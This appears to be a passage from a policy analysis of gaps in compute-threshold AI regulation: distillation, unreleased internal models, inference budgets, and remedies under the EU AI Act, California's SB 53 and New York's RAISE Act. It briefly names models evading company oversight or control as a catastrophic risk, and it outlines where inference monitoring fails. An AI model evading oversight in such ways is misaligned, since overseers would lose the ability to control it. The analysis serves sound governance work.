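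Distillation could leave a large amount of compute outside regulation. Suppose a laboratory trains a teacher model with 5×10^25 FLOP and 10^12 active parameters, and never sells it. The teacher generates 10^12 tokens of training text for a smaller model, which takes 2×10^24 FLOP. The smaller model takes 6×10^24 FLOP to pre-train and 6×10^23 to train on the teacher's text. Its total, including the teacher's generation, is 8.6×10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory can sell it without reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25. The teacher is at five times the threshold but is arguably still a research model.

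California's law is better suited to this problem because it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

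New York will require similar summaries and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act exempts universities doing academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

Neither state requires a public report on an unreleased model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for any purpose other than evaluation. OpenAI would therefore not have had to publish one for the o3 preview that it described and tested with ARC Prize in December 2024 but never released in that form.

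A further limit is that SB 53 doesn't count faster research as a catastrophic risk, though news of it matters greatly to investors and regulators. Its definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out unsupervised, and models that evade control, and only when these could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. In 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon dramatically speed up its progress, and the public learned of the warning from the company's share prospectus.

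### Testing at a stated inference budget

Regulators could keep the thresholds and require developers to test each model with as much inference as customers will be able to use. Ord says the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, already requires them to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi proposes also requiring developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget and at lower ones, and keep full reasoning traces from high-risk uses for auditors to inspect.

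Tests that use little inference can badly understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts will produce a success only about 1% of the time, while someone who can make 10,000 attempts and recognise a success will almost certainly get one. Developers could start testing with more inference immediately, since this needs no new science.

They would have to pay for them, though. In the example, 10,000 test answers cost $111 at the normal budget and $1.1 million at 10,000 times that budget. A limit per request also does little to restrict the total compute used by an agent that makes hundreds of requests for one task, or by a customer who samples 1,000 answers and picks the best. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't set a limit. Caparelli Piochi suggests a disclosure in the model's documentation for that case. He accepts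 that reasoning traces are useful only if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

This remedy addresses the deployment scenario more directly than the others available. It would work better if regulators based the test budget on what a determined user could afford over the next few years rather than on the developer's product settings.

### Capability thresholds and lower compute lines

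Testing only helps with models the law already covers. Ord suggests that regulators could decide which models to cover based on what the models can do with plenty of inference compute. The EU can already do this, because the Commission may designate a model whose capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. California would need new legislation. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check.

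Compute works better than capability as a regulatory threshold because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and the result depends on which tests the developer runs and how much inference compute it allows. The European Commission also defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the best current models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better one. A capability threshold is therefore more useful as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

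Ord also suggests adding a lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference compute. He admits this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also now cover a great many models, since reasoning training has become routine and 10^24 FLOP costs about $6 million at the prices used above.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act took a narrower approach. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. That clause would have covered the smaller model in the distillation example if the laboratory spent more than that and the teacher met the law's other conditions. The amended definition does not include the clause.

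### Duties on companies instead of models

Ord thinks the loss of transparency strengthens the case for an "entity-based" approach, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Regulators would place duties on a company based on its size or activities, regardless of which model it uses. The duties would cover teacher models, unreleased models and large-scale internal use without anyone having to decide when one model ends and the next begins. The Commission finds that distillation and merging weights make models hard to tell apart.

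California and New York already do this in part, since their strictest duties fall on companies above a certain revenue. But revenue is a poor test for the training scenario. A laboratory that is funded by investors and keeps its best model private may have little revenue, so it would be exempt from the quarterly summaries even if its model were far over the compute threshold. The first version of New York's law instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Spending would be a better test here, because a laboratory can't train frontier models without spending heavily.

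Rules that put duties only on large companies miss small companies and people who run someone else's open or stolen weights. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Such duties are therefore a good way to deal with hidden models at large laboratories, but they don't address the few expensive runs that lower the cost of misuse.

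### Reports on internal models

Ord would require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. Without these disclosures, governments would have no reliable way to tell that progress had sped up if repeated amplification and distillation ever works. The quarterly summaries in California and New York could include this information, but they currently only have to cover catastrophic risk. A developer could add its best internal test scores, the inference budget used to achieve them, and the compute it spends on rollouts and internal agents. It presumably tracks most of this already.

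Companies can reasonably object that such reports would be valuable to competitors and spies. California partly addresses this by keeping the summaries confidential and exempting them from its public records law, but that leaves the public as uninformed as before. A regulator also needs a way to check the reports. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an office that receives only a summary will struggle to recognise them.

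### Rules at the point of inference

A regulator could also set rules for running models, for example by requiring cloud companies to monitor unusually heavy use or verify which model a customer is running. In February 2025, Ord objected to including inference in the thresholds because the current approach regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A rule about use would have to cover millions of customers instead of a handful of developers.

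Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference. For 15 of them, he finds that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but he does not rate whether it would be good enough for a regulator. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

The mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too sophisticated. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform can survive it. A commercial provider could notice a customer who suddenly uses 10,000 times the normal compute on questions about pathogens, which training thresholds would miss. Such monitoring would not detect a thief running the model on 76 chips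 of their own. It would also miss a laboratory generating rollouts on its own cluster, unless the rules covered internal inference too.
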